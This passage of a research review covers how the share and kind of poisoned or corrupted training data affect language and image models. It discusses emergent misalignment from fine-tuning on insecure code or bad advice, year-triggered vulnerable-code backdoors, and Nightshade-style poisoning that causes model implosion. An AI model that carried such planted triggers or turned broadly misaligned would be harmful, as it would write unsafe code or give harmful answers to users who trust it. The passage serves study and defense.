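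The conditional poison share helps explain the results for insecure code. In the data of Dubiński and colleagues, all the code was insecure and all the benign examples were chat. Adding chat lowered the overall share of bad data, but the bad share among code examples stayed at 100%, which fits the nearly flat rate on code-like prompts. The OpenAI team mixed secure and insecure code, so adding good examples also lowered the bad share among code. An estimate of the tolerable share of bad data therefore means little without a description of the good data.

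Kaplan's results show that a threshold can also depend on how the model produces its answers. With reasoning on, the model seemed to resist training data that was three-quarters harmful. But with the same parameters and reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful data rose, and measurements of the network's internal state also changed steadily. Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, changed steadily too. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though Kaplan considers this estimate less certain.

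A larger share of bad data can weaken the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment peaked at an intermediate share on some individual questions and appeared abruptly on others. When Clarke and colleagues kept the size of a fine-tuning set constant, the hidden behaviour was strongest with 30% poisoned examples and absent with 100%, when no clean examples tied it to the trigger. Their simple regression model predicts a smooth rise and fall and a minimum number of poisoned examples, but its constants are illustrative, so it cannot predict where the peak will be.

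The number and choice of examples matter as well. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters only on wrong career advice. After training on all 5,900 examples, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Training on 1% of the examples had little effect, but after training on 5%, or about 295 examples, between 20% and 60% of answers were misaligned, depending on which examples the team chose. The share of bad examples was 100% in every run, so it cannot explain the difference.

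### Is there a switch inside the model?

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the loss on bad fine-tuning data because it makes wrong answers more likely, but it also causes other kinds of bad behaviour. They found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding activity in this direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made fine-tuned models behave better.

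*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model. The experimenters identified a small set of persona directions before any fine-tuning. When they removed these directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was 0% instead of 27.7%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment that grew with the amount added, up to 45.4%.

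The persona explanation accounts for why the damage is broad, but it does not predict a threshold. If a model adopted the malicious persona as often as the data suggested, misalignment would rise in proportion to the share of bad examples. A threshold would require something more, such as a resistance to changing persona that small amounts of bad data cannot overcome. None of these studies derives such a resistance or calculates from the data the share of bad examples at which behaviour would change suddenly.

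### Are larger models easier to change?

The widest test of model size in fine-tuning found that susceptibility increased gradually with size. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 0% to 2% were poisoned. One kind of poison contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another politically biased answers, and a third taught the model to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year. The team scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 and fitted its increase during fine-tuning against the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between families and poison rates.

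| Poison | Slope per unit of log size | Standard error | p-value | Increase for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Vulnerable code in a certain year | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms. The result for vulnerable code is not statistically significant. The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend for the first two kinds of poison, with larger models learning less of the unwanted behaviour. Bowen and colleagues note that its smallest model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than its larger ones unusually robust. They found no sign that the effect of model size depended on the poison rate, but they tested no rate between 0% and 0.5%.

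In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report what looks like a threshold in model size for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. Only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. Misalignment also appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it became measurable, the affected models had on average learned 93% of the coding task.

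Emergent misalignment does not always require a model with at least 200 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues found emergent misalignment from bad advice in every model they tested, including some with about 1 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on a broader set of behaviours and found no clear relationship with size. The threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found may be specific to insecure code, which had the weaker effect in the OpenAI experiments, or to their short training runs of about 40 steps.

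### Jumps that come from the measurement

A behaviour can change gradually and still appear to jump if the test counts only extreme cases. Suppose the harmfulness of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean starts at 0 and rises by 0.4 for every 10% of bad training data, and a grader counts an answer as misaligned if its harmfulness exceeds 3. The measured rate of misaligned answers is 0.1% with no bad data, 0.3% at 5%, 2% at 25%, 16% at 50% and 50% at 75%. At 5% bad data, a test of 100 answers would probably find no misaligned ones, although the average answer is already more harmful.

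The OpenAI results fit this pattern. Their grader also used a cutoff, and the persona direction became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Small tests make the problem worse. *CANARY* (2026) detected harmful output only when at least 7.5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but it used 30 prompts. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, 30 prompts will produce no harmful answers more than half the time. With a different measure, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that training data with 1% misaligned samples lowered an honesty score by 25% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 8% in an 8-billion-parameter model.

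A threshold sometimes remains even on a finer scale. Kaplan graded the reasoning model's answers both as aligned or misaligned and on a seven-point scale, and neither measure changed until more than 75% of the data was harmful. The gradual change was visible only with reasoning turned off or in measurements inside the network. For the biographies, Gu and colleagues scored recall by exact matches, which can exaggerate a jump, but they found the same transitions in the continuous validation loss. The capacity threshold is therefore supported by both a derivation and evidence that does not depend on a scoring cutoff.

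Evidence for sudden change during a single fine-tuning run is weaker. Earlier work reported that a model's parameters abruptly change direction when it becomes misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and safe financial advice in turn, and found that such changes of direction did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from further risky advice. Once the team matched the lengths, risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

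## Why do text-to-image models fail on prompts that nobody poisoned?

Poisoning one concept in an image generator's training data also changes similar concepts, and poisoning hundreds at once ruins images of almost everything, including concepts that no poisoned caption mentions. A model that copied its training data exactly would still draw seashells as well as before if no poisoned caption mentioned them, because the conditional poison share for "seashell" would be zero.

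*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reported both effects. Its attack produces training pairs whose captions name one concept while the images carry the features of another. Few of the billions of images a model learns from show any one concept, so poison can make up a large share of that concept's images even when it is a tiny share of the whole training set. About 100 Nightshade samples could change what a model drew for one concept. Earlier attacks typically needed poison to approach 20% of the whole training set, which seemed impossible for models trained on so many images.

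Poison's effects probably spread to similar concepts because the model represents related words by similar lists of numbers, so a change in its response to one word also changes its response to the others. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) also found that poison affects prompts it does not target, and that conceptual similarity is an important factor. Similarity cannot explain why unrelated concepts fail too. The Nightshade experiments showed that they do but offered no theory of why, and Ding and colleagues set out to develop one.

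### Inside the model's link between words and pictures

These models use a text encoder, which turns a caption into numbers, and an image encoder, which compresses a picture. Both stay fixed while the training data changes the denoising network, including its cross-attention layers, which connect each word with regions of the picture. A cross-attention map shows those connections for one word as a greyscale image. In a healthy model, the map for "bird" has the outline of a bird.

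Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on 20,000 image-caption pairs, 200 of which were mismatched. When the mismatched pairs put "bird" in the captions of chandelier images, the model drew chandeliers when asked for birds, and its attention map for the word "bird" outlined a chandelier. When the mismatched pairs instead put "fish" in the captions of bicycle images, the model still drew birds correctly.

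The team then poisoned 100 to 500 concepts at once, with only 40 mismatched pairs for each. As the number of poisoned concepts rose, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon" became scattered noise and the pictures became meaningless, although neither word was poisoned or close in meaning to a poisoned word. Ding and colleagues call this model implosion. It also occurred in models they trained from scratch.

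### Alignment Difficulty

The theory replaces cross-attention with a simpler problem, matching two graphs. In the first graph, each point is the numerical representation of a text, and the line between two points is weighted by how similar the texts are. The second graph is built the same way from images. The model has to learn which image point belongs to each text point, and the training pairs are examples of correct matches. Ding and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about what cross-attention does and do not derive it from the network's equations.

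Two kinds of prior knowledge can help with the matching. A text and an image may already resemble each other, as the word "bird" and a picture of a bird do in CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in a common space. The graphs may also have similar shapes, so that texts with close meanings belong to images with close contents. Alignment Difficulty (AD) measures how far the training pairs depart from both. For N pairs of an image xᵢ and a text yᵢ,

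AD = (α/N)·Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1−α)/N²)·Σᵢₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|.

The feature term sums the distance between each image and its own caption. The structure term sums over all pairs of samples, comparing the distance between their images with the distance between their texts. All distances are computed with CLIP and lie between 0 and 1. The weight α is 0.8, a value taken from earlier work on aligning texts with images. The formula adapts the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which searches for the best matching between two graphs, whereas AD scores the matching given by the training pairs.

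A small example dataset has two correctly captioned pictures each of birds, chandeliers and fish. The distance between two images, or between two texts, is 0 if they show or name the same concept and 1 otherwise. The distance between an image and its caption is 0 if they agree and 1 if they do not. Every term is then 0, so AD is 0.

Now replace one of the bird pictures with a chandelier and keep its caption.

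- One pair in six disagrees, so the average feature distance is 1/6.
- The new picture differs from the remaining bird picture although both captions say "bird". It also matches the two chandelier pictures although the captions differ. That makes three conflicts. The double sum counts each of them twice, and 6/36 is again 1/6.
- AD is 0.8/6 + 0.2/6, or about 0.17.

Ding and colleagues interpret AD as the learning capacity that a dataset demands, but another change to the same example casts doubt on this. If we swap the captions of all the bird and chandelier pictures, the structure term stays at zero, because pictures with the same caption still show the same thing. Four pairs in six disagree, so AD is 0.53, three times as high as with one mismatch. Yet the swapped data takes no extra capacity to learn, because a model trained from scratch would just learn "chandelier" as the name for birds.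 The feature term measures disagreement with CLIP's existing associations, so it is a sensible measure of effort only for a model that starts out with the usual associations.

Fine-tuning needs a separate formula. The base models had learned from more than 170 million pairs, so adding 50,000 new ones to the pool would hardly change its AD, although fine-tuning clearly changes the model. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a weighted average,

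(1−λ)·AD(original data) + λ·AD(fine-tuning data),

where λ, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly the new data overwrites the old. They do not estimate λ. Since the original data is the same for every poisoned version of a model, they compare only the AD of the fine-tuning data.

### Why one poisoned concept barely raises the score

Suppose an adversary replaces m of the N training pairs, all for one concept. Each replacement raises that pair's feature distance by at most 1, so the average rises by at most m/N, the poisoned fraction ε. The feature term of AD therefore rises by at most αε.

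The structure term changes mainly where a poisoned pair meets an unpoisoned sample of its own concept or a sample of the target concept, the one that its image shows. If these concepts have n_p and n_t samples, there are m·(n_p − m + n_t) such meetings, and the double sum counts each twice. Dividing by N² gives a maximum rise of

2(1−α)·ε·((n_p + n_t)/N − ε).

The derivation assumes that poisoned pairs relate to all other concepts in much the same way as the pairs they replaced. If a dataset has 50,000 samples, with 1,000 for each of the two concepts, and 500 samples are poisoned, ε is 1%. The feature term can then add 0.008 and the structure term only 0.00012, so the maximum is roughly αε.

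Ding and colleagues conjecture from this that a model learns such a dataset about as well as a clean one, including the wrong association. In a test with five models, each with a different poisoned concept and 1% poison, AD was 0.4444, compared with 0.441 for clean data. The models drew the poisoned concept correctly in only 12% of images. They drew unpoisoned concepts correctly in 83% of images, compared with 90% for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

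Like the total variation distance, AD can therefore stay almost the same while one concept changes completely.

### One theorem and one conjecture

The theorem on poisoning more concepts concerns only the data. It shows that if clean samples of different concepts are well separated, both as texts and as images, then the poison can be chosen so that AD increases with the number of poisoned concepts.

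Ding and colleagues prove it with the zero-or-one distances of the small example. Let each concept have n samples, and replace m of them in each of K concepts, using a different target for each. AD is zero beforehand. Afterwards it is at least

α·mK/N + 4(1−α)·m(n−m)·K/N²,

which grows with K.

Because m stays fixed, the total amount of poison also grows with K, and this accounts for nearly all of the increase in the bound. For example, suppose there are 1,000 concepts with 50 samples each, and 4,000 samples (8%) are poisoned. The bound is 0.0640 if the poison covers 100 concepts with 40 samples each, and 0.0641 if it covers all 1,000 concepts with four samples each. The theorem is consistent with the idea that breadth matters, but breadth barely changes its bound when the total amount of poison is fixed.

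The explanation of implosion is a conjecture. With enough poisoned concepts, AD supposedly exceeds the model's capacity. "Bird" becomes entangled with chandeliers, chandeliers with whatever else the poison attaches to them, and so on, until even unpoisoned concepts are involved. The model can't learn all these associations, so for each prompt it produces a weighted average of the associated images, which doesn't look like anything recognizable. The capacity theory in the previous section also attributes damage to having too much to learn, but it derives a threshold from a model of storage. The explanation of implosion doesn't derive the capacity or the averaging from a calculation.

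Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, give a more formal version for models in which many planted associations accumulate. Let E_T(c) be the text vector of a concept and E_I(y) the image vector of a picture attached to it. The alignment loss is the average of

1 − cos(E_T(c), E_I(y))

over the poisoned pairs, and training changes the cross-attention by a weighted sum of the gradients of this loss. When one concept has several incompatible pictures, their gradients compete. A short calculation illustrates the outcome. If k image vectors are all at right angles to one another, the text vector that minimises the loss points midway between them, and its cosine with each is 1/√k. With two pictures that is 0.71, and with 16 it is 0.25, so the word ends up close to none of them.

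The formula makes averaging plausible for a concept with many targets, but Ding and colleagues gave each poisoned concept only one target. Wang and colleagues also describe interference between poisoned concepts whose cross-attention patterns overlap, but they do not calculate how much damage a given overlap causes. Their formula also does not cover unpoisoned concepts. Finally, a diffusion model with enough capacity does not have to average. It could act as a faithful learner, sometimes drawing a bird and sometimes a chandelier.

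### How well does AD track the damage?

In the main experiment, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of captioned web images. They chose the poisoned concepts at random from 500 common nouns and used 40 poisoned pairs for each. The team calls this a very weak form of poisoning, which is true for each concept, but poisoning 500 concepts takes 20,000 pairs, or 40% of the data.

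The experiments used two kinds of poison. Dirty-label poison pairs a caption with a plainly wrong picture. Clean-label poison uses a picture that looks right to a person but has been altered so that a model's internal representation of it resembles that of another concept.

Each model then generated five images for each of 1,000 concepts, 500 of which came from the pool of nouns that could be poisoned. Utility is the share of images that pass two automatic CLIP-based tests, one for matching the prompt and one for visual appeal.

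| Poison | Poisoned concepts | Poisoned fraction | Feature term, before weighting | Structure term, before weighting | AD | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.514 | 0.149 | 0.441 | 0.884 |
| Dirty label | 100 | 8% | 0.551 | 0.148 | 0.470 | 0.576 |
| Dirty label | 250 | 20% | 0.608 | 0.146 | 0.515 | 0.416 |
| Dirty label | 500 | 40% | 0.703 | 0.144 | 0.592 | 0.356 |
| Clean label | 100 | 8% | 0.520 | 0.148 | 0.446 | 0.663 |
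| Clean label | 250 | 20% | 0.531 | 0.145 | 0.453 | 0.552 |
| Clean label | 500 | 40% | 0.547 | 0.137 | 0.465 | 0.473 |

For each kind of poison, utility falls as AD rises. Poisoning also damages unpoisoned concepts about as much as poisoned ones. When 500 concepts were poisoned with dirty labels, 34% of the pictures of unpoisoned concepts matched their prompt, compared with 37% for poisoned concepts and 90% in the clean model. Poisoning 500 rarer nouns instead, ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency, gave almost the same AD and almost the same utility on unpoisoned concepts.

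But within one kind of poison, AD is little more than the poisoned fraction rescaled. At all three doses, the feature term rises by about 0.47 times ε for dirty labels and about 0.08 times ε for clean labels. Any quantity that falls steadily as ε rises would correlate with AD equally well. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned concepts from the effect of the amount of poison, because both rise together. Spreading a fixed amount of poison over more concepts would separate them.

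AD fails to rank different kinds of poison correctly, which is where it could add information that ε lacks. The clean-label set with 500 concepts has a slightly lower AD than the dirty-label set with 100 (0.465 against 0.470), so it should do less harm. But it leads to lower utility (0.473 against 0.576). Random variation in the generated pictures can't explain this utility gap, because the standard error of each utility figure would be only about 0.016 even if all five pictures of a concept always passed or failed together. Changing α would not reverse the AD ranking, since both the feature term and the structure term are lower for the clean-label set.

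A probable reason is that AD is computed from CLIP's representation of the data, not from that of the model's own image encoder. In CLIP's representation, an altered bird picture is still close to a bird, so it is scored as nearly correct, while the model learns from a representation closer to a chandelier. With 250 and 500 poisoned concepts, clean-label poison also reduced visual appeal more than dirty-label poison did, and AD does not measure appeal.

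Entanglement between concepts, the conjectured cause of implosion, should show up in AD's structure term as conflicts between which texts are close and which images are close. This term rises with the number of poisoned concepts in the theorem's simplified setting, but in the real data it falls, from 0.149 to 0.144 with dirty labels and to 0.137 with clean ones. Ding and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen targets change the structure in directions that partly cancel, and that the associations in poisoned pairs are strong relative to the messy structure of real captions. This may be right, but the structure term still doesn't support the conjectured cause.

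### No visible threshold

If a model implodes when AD exceeds its capacity, it should tolerate small increases and then fail. The dirty-label results show the opposite pattern. The first rise in AD, of 0.029, lowered utility by 0.31. The next, of 0.045, lowered it by 0.16, and the last, of 0.077, lowered it by 0.06.

The pass mark in the matching test does not explain this pattern. For the clean model, CLIP's matching scores had a standard deviation of 0.0276, and the pass mark was 0.236. If the poisoned models' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the pass rates for unpoisoned concepts imply that the average score fell by 0.024 with the first 100 poisoned concepts, by 0.016 with the next 150 and by 0.007 with the last 250. There might still be a threshold below 100 poisoned concepts, where the only test used a single concept.

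The effect of the same data also varies greatly between models. Ding and colleagues repeated the dirty-label experiment with two later versions of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and XL, and with models trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs. The table gives each model's utility. The data for the last column has an AD within 0.001 of the value shown.

| AD | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | Version XL | Trained from scratch |
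|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.441 | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.877 | 0.728 |
| 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.181 | 0.495 | 0.522 |
| 0.515 | 0.416 | 0.170 | 0.456 | 0.468 |
| 0.592 | 0.356 | 0.116 | 0.384 | 0.478 |

In the models trained from scratch, doubling the poison from 20% to 40% did no further damage. Version 2.1 failed differently from the other models. With 100 poisoned concepts, 85% of its pictures still passed the matching test, but only 29% passed the test of visual appeal, and many were blocks of a single colour. The matching test is unreliable for such pictures because CLIP sometimes gives an uninformative picture a passing score. Ding and colleagues suspect that the encoders or decoders of the two later versions cope badly with the unusual representations that a failing model produces. If so, part of the damage arises outside the link between words and pictures that AD describes.

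Two smaller datasets give some evidence that variety matters. One of them, CIFAR-10, has only ten kinds of object, and each caption was just the object's name. With eight kinds poisoned, 32% of the training pairs were mismatched and AD was 0.39, up from 0.21 with two kinds poisoned. The model still drew the two unpoisoned kinds correctly 87% of the time, more often than models with less poison drew their unpoisoned kinds. Ding and colleagues see no implosion here and attribute this to how simple the associations are, although accuracy varied a great deal between kinds.

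The other dataset, ImageNet, has 1,000 kinds of object. The team fine-tuned a model on 5,000 pictures from 100 of them. Accuracy on unpoisoned kinds fell from 74% to 57% when half of those 100 kinds were poisoned, and to 19% when all of them were. In that last case, every pair in the fine-tuning set was wrong, so we can't infer much from that result about how much poison a model can withstand when most of its data is correct.

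AD also treats every added mismatch as harmful, but *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) found that slightly corrupting captions or labels improved image quality and diversity.

### What a defender can do with the score

Ding and colleagues state three limits of their analysis. It cannot predict the AD at which a model will implode, because that depends on the architecture and the encoders. AD values from different datasets are not comparable. The formulas do not cover fine-tuning a model that is already poisoned.

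A developer can still compute each pair's contribution to AD and discard the pairs that contribute most, but this works poorly against clean-label poison. Discarding the half of the poisoned pairs whose images match their captions worst would also discard 21% of the clean pairs. In a dataset with 40% poison, the poisoned fraction would fall only to about 30%. The structure term doesn't help because its distribution is almost the same for poisoned and clean pairs. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) points out that vision-language models now write the captions for training images, so a mismatch can also begin with a captioning model's mistake.

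Repairing an imploded model is slow. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the model with 500 clean-label concepts on clean data. The share of its pictures that matched the prompt rose from 57% to 70% after 10,000 clean pairs, but only to 73% after 30,000, compared with 90% originally. They conclude that going back to a version saved before the poisoning is probably more efficient.

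## Why does the same corruption rate seem to harm some models more than others?

The image generators that Ding and colleagues poisoned lost most of their ability to follow prompts, while language models seem to tolerate a lot of bad text. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) compared the two kinds of model, along with image classifiers, by adding random errors to their training data at the same rates. The language model seemed only mildly affected, and the image generator did very badly. Much of this contrast comes from how Peng and Jin scored the models.

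The language model was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced some of the tokens that the model had to predict with random ones, but left the preceding tokens intact. The image generator was a diffusion model that receives a class label, such as "cat", instead of a caption. For the generator and the classifiers, they replaced some labels with random wrong ones. They trained longer when they added more errors, so that each model trained on the same number of correct examples.

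The generator's score is the share of its images that a separate classifier assigned to the requested class. This share is listed in the table as "agreement". CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Model | Training data | Score | No errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web text | Loss per clean token | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | Agreement | 94.1% | 40.6% |
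| Diffusion model | CIFAR-100 | Agreement | 65.2% | 17.0% |
| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| Classifier | ImageNet, 10 classes | Accuracy | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| Classifier | ImageNet, 100 classes | Accuracy | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| Classifier | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% |

### Richer inputs and more correct data

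Peng and Jin explain the differences partly by the richness of conditioning, meaning how much information a model's input contains about its output. GPT-2 predicts each token from up to 1,024 earlier tokens, and a classifier predicts a label from a whole image. The diffusion model has to generate a whole image from a single label, so it has little other information to use when the label is wrong.

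To test this idea, they trained two models of the same design on 287,113 examples each, one to translate sentences and one to summarise news articles. Nearly all the sentences had at most 153 tokens, while the articles had up to about 2,343. They replaced some of the correct outputs with outputs from a barely trained model. When half the outputs were bad, the loss rose by 31.5% in translation and 17.9% in summarisation.

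The result agrees with the explanation, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, as Peng and Jin acknowledge. The barely trained translator may also have made worse mistakes than the barely trained summariser. The percentages exaggerate the gap because the summariser started with a higher loss. Loss per token rose by 0.80 for the translator and 0.61 for the summariser.

The other part of the explanation is the total amount of correct data, or absolute information content. Random errors pull the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, so enough correct examples can outweigh them. In an untrained GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the gradients of clean samples and 0.001 for those of corrupted samples. Averaging over more samples should therefore help, and GPT-2 learned from data with 50% errors only when its batches were twelve times as large.

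The ImageNet results support this part. Classifiers trained on 10 and 100 classes lost 12 and 19 percentage points, but the one trained on all 1.28 million images lost nothing. However, it trained on the corrupted data for twice as long, and it lost 2.7 points when training length was held fixed. The full dataset has more classes as well as more images, so the experiment does not show which of the two protects the classifier.

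### What exact copying predicts

Peng and Jin do not compare their results with a faithful learner, but the mixture formula gives a prediction for each kind of model.

For GPT-2, the clean preceding tokens contain no information about whether the next token is wrong. If e is the share of wrong tokens, a model that copies the training distribution exactly multiplies the clean probability of every token by 1−e and spreads the remaining e evenly over the vocabulary. The bound for exact copying limits the rise in its clean loss to −ln(1−e) per token. At e = 50%, that limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the measured rise was 0.72. When whole documents are poisoned, the rise per token is far smaller.

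Another set of runs had a fixed training length, so the wrong tokens replaced correct ones. The measured rises were slightly above the predicted maximum, as expected for models that saw fewer correct tokens.

| Wrong tokens | Predicted maximum rise in clean loss | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23.1% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33.3% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The loss on the corrupted training data gives another check. With 50% errors, a faithful learner has a loss of about 3.5 on the correct tokens and about ln(2 × 50,257), or 11.5, on the random ones, since the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The predicted average is about 7.5, and the measured loss was 7.58.

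GPT-2 therefore seems to have learned the errors at about the rate they occur. If it wrote text by sampling from its own distribution, about half the tokens would be random, and only about one in a million 20-token passages would contain no random tokens. Peng and Jin did not score any text that the model wrote. A rise of 0.72 in loss also means perplexity doubled, from about 18 to 36.

Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* that if label errors depend only on an image's true class, an image generator that copies its training distribution exactly learns a mixture of the clean classes for each label, in the proportions found in the data. With an error rate of e, agreement between labels and generated images should then be about 1−e times its value without errors.

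| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, predicted | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-100, predicted | CIFAR-100, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| 23.1% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 50.2% | 38.9% |
| 33.3% | 62.7% | 57.9% | 43.5% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 47.0% | 40.6% | 32.6% | 17.0% |

The prediction is good for CIFAR-10 and much worse for CIFAR-100.

A classifier also learns a probability for each label, but its accuracy depends only on which label is most likely. With ten classes and 50% of labels randomly wrong, a classifier that learns these frequencies exactly gives the right label a probability of 50% and each wrong label about 5.6%. The right label remains the most likely until 90% of the labels are wrong, or 99% with 100 classes, so accuracy should not fall in these experiments.

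The same ten-class faithful learner can thus look robust or fragile, depending on the metric. With 50% errors, its loss on clean data rises by at most 0.69 and its most likely label is always right, but half the labels it samples are wrong. Most of the contrast between GPT-2 and the image generator arises because GPT-2 was scored on its loss and the generator on its samples. Exact copying of the training distribution accounts for 0.69 of the 0.72 rise in GPT-2's loss. It also accounts for 47 of the 53 points the generator lost on CIFAR-10 and 33 of the 48 it lost on CIFAR-100.

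A generator can produce classes in different proportions from those in its training data. Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the score for the requested label and the score without a label. In an idealised calculation with equally common classes, guidance of strength 2 squares each class's share of the images under the requested label, then rescales the results to add up to one. If there are ten classes and half the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly, the right class has a squared share of 0.25 and the nine wrong classes together have 0.028. About 90% of the generated images would then show the right class, compared with 50% without guidance.

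### What exact copying does not explain

The generator did worse than a faithful learner, and the gap grew with the number of errors and classes. According to Peng and Jin's formula, random errors in half the labels destroy 78% of the labels' information with 10 classes and 65% with 100, which would suggest that CIFAR-100 should suffer less. But they point out that the amount of data per class changes along with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the model may have had too few correct examples to learn what each label means.

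Na and colleagues also measured how accurately a classifier trained only on generated images labels real ones, and saw a similar difference. With 40% wrong labels, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 47.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 39.5% to 15.4% for CIFAR-100. This is a less direct test of the 1−e rule, because the classifier may ignore some of the mislabelled images or memorise them.

A developer who knows how often each class is mislabeled as each other class can avoid some of the damage. Na and colleagues train the network so that a weighted average of its scores for all classes matches the corrupted data. Its score for each single class then approaches the clean one. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, this correction lowered class-wise FID, which compares generated and real images separately for each class, from 30.5 to 15.9, compared with 10.2 for clean training.

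*DELTA* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar improvement without knowing the error rates, by having the diffusion model estimate each image's true class as it trains. At the same error rate, the method's class-wise FID was 13.9, against 29.8 without the correction. The ordinary FID, which ignores the labels, was slightly better without the correction (3.3 against 3.5), so a defender who monitors only the ordinary FID would miss the problem. In Peng and Jin's experiments, the ordinary FID barely changed on CIFAR-10 even with 50% wrong labels.

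The classifiers on the smaller datasets also did worse than predicted, losing 10 to 19 points where a faithful learner would lose none. The way errors enter the data probably matters too. Peng and Jin introduced them dynamically during training. Wu and colleagues used a lower error rate, but their ordinary classifier reached only 67% on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. This is probably partly because they corrupted the dataset in advance, so the network was trained repeatedly on the same wrong labels and could memorise them. The two teams also used different networks.

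Exact copying of the corrupted data explains almost none of the damage in translation and summarisation. The bad outputs there were whole texts, so a model that exactly copied the mix of good and bad outputs would see its loss rise by at most 0.69 per text, or about 0.03 per token for a 25-token text. The measured rises were 0.80 and 0.61 per token. Another cause may be that these models trained for a fixed number of steps and so saw only half as many correct outputs.

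### Why systematic errors are different

Peng and Jin also trained classifiers on labels with systematic errors, in which every mislabelled image of a class received the same wrong label. The table compares these classifiers' accuracy with that of the classifiers trained on labels with random errors.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, systematic | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, systematic |
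|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 9.1% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 23.1% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33.3% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

One proposed explanation for the collapse at 50% corruption is that the gradients from systematic errors all pull the parameters in the same direction, so they do not cancel as those from random errors do. This suggests that systematic errors should do more harm than random ones at every corruption rate. But the two kinds did similar damage at rates up to 33%, and on CIFAR-100 systematic errors did less damage at 23%.

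Assuming that the model is a faithful learner explains when accuracy collapses. The right label remains the most likely as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. At 50%, the right and wrong labels are equally common, so the model would choose between them at random. Accuracy should then halve, to 47% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the measured values. The loss and the accuracy of sampled labels would barely distinguish the two kinds of error, since the loss would still rise by at most 0.69 and half the sampled labels would still be wrong.

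Deliberate poison is usually systematic, because an attacker wants one particular result. A model that always gives its most likely answer may therefore show no sign of the poison until the conditional poison share approaches 50%, and then switch to the attacker's answer. If the model samples its answers instead, the attacker's answer appears at lower shares, but only some of the time.

### Can a little corruption make a model better?

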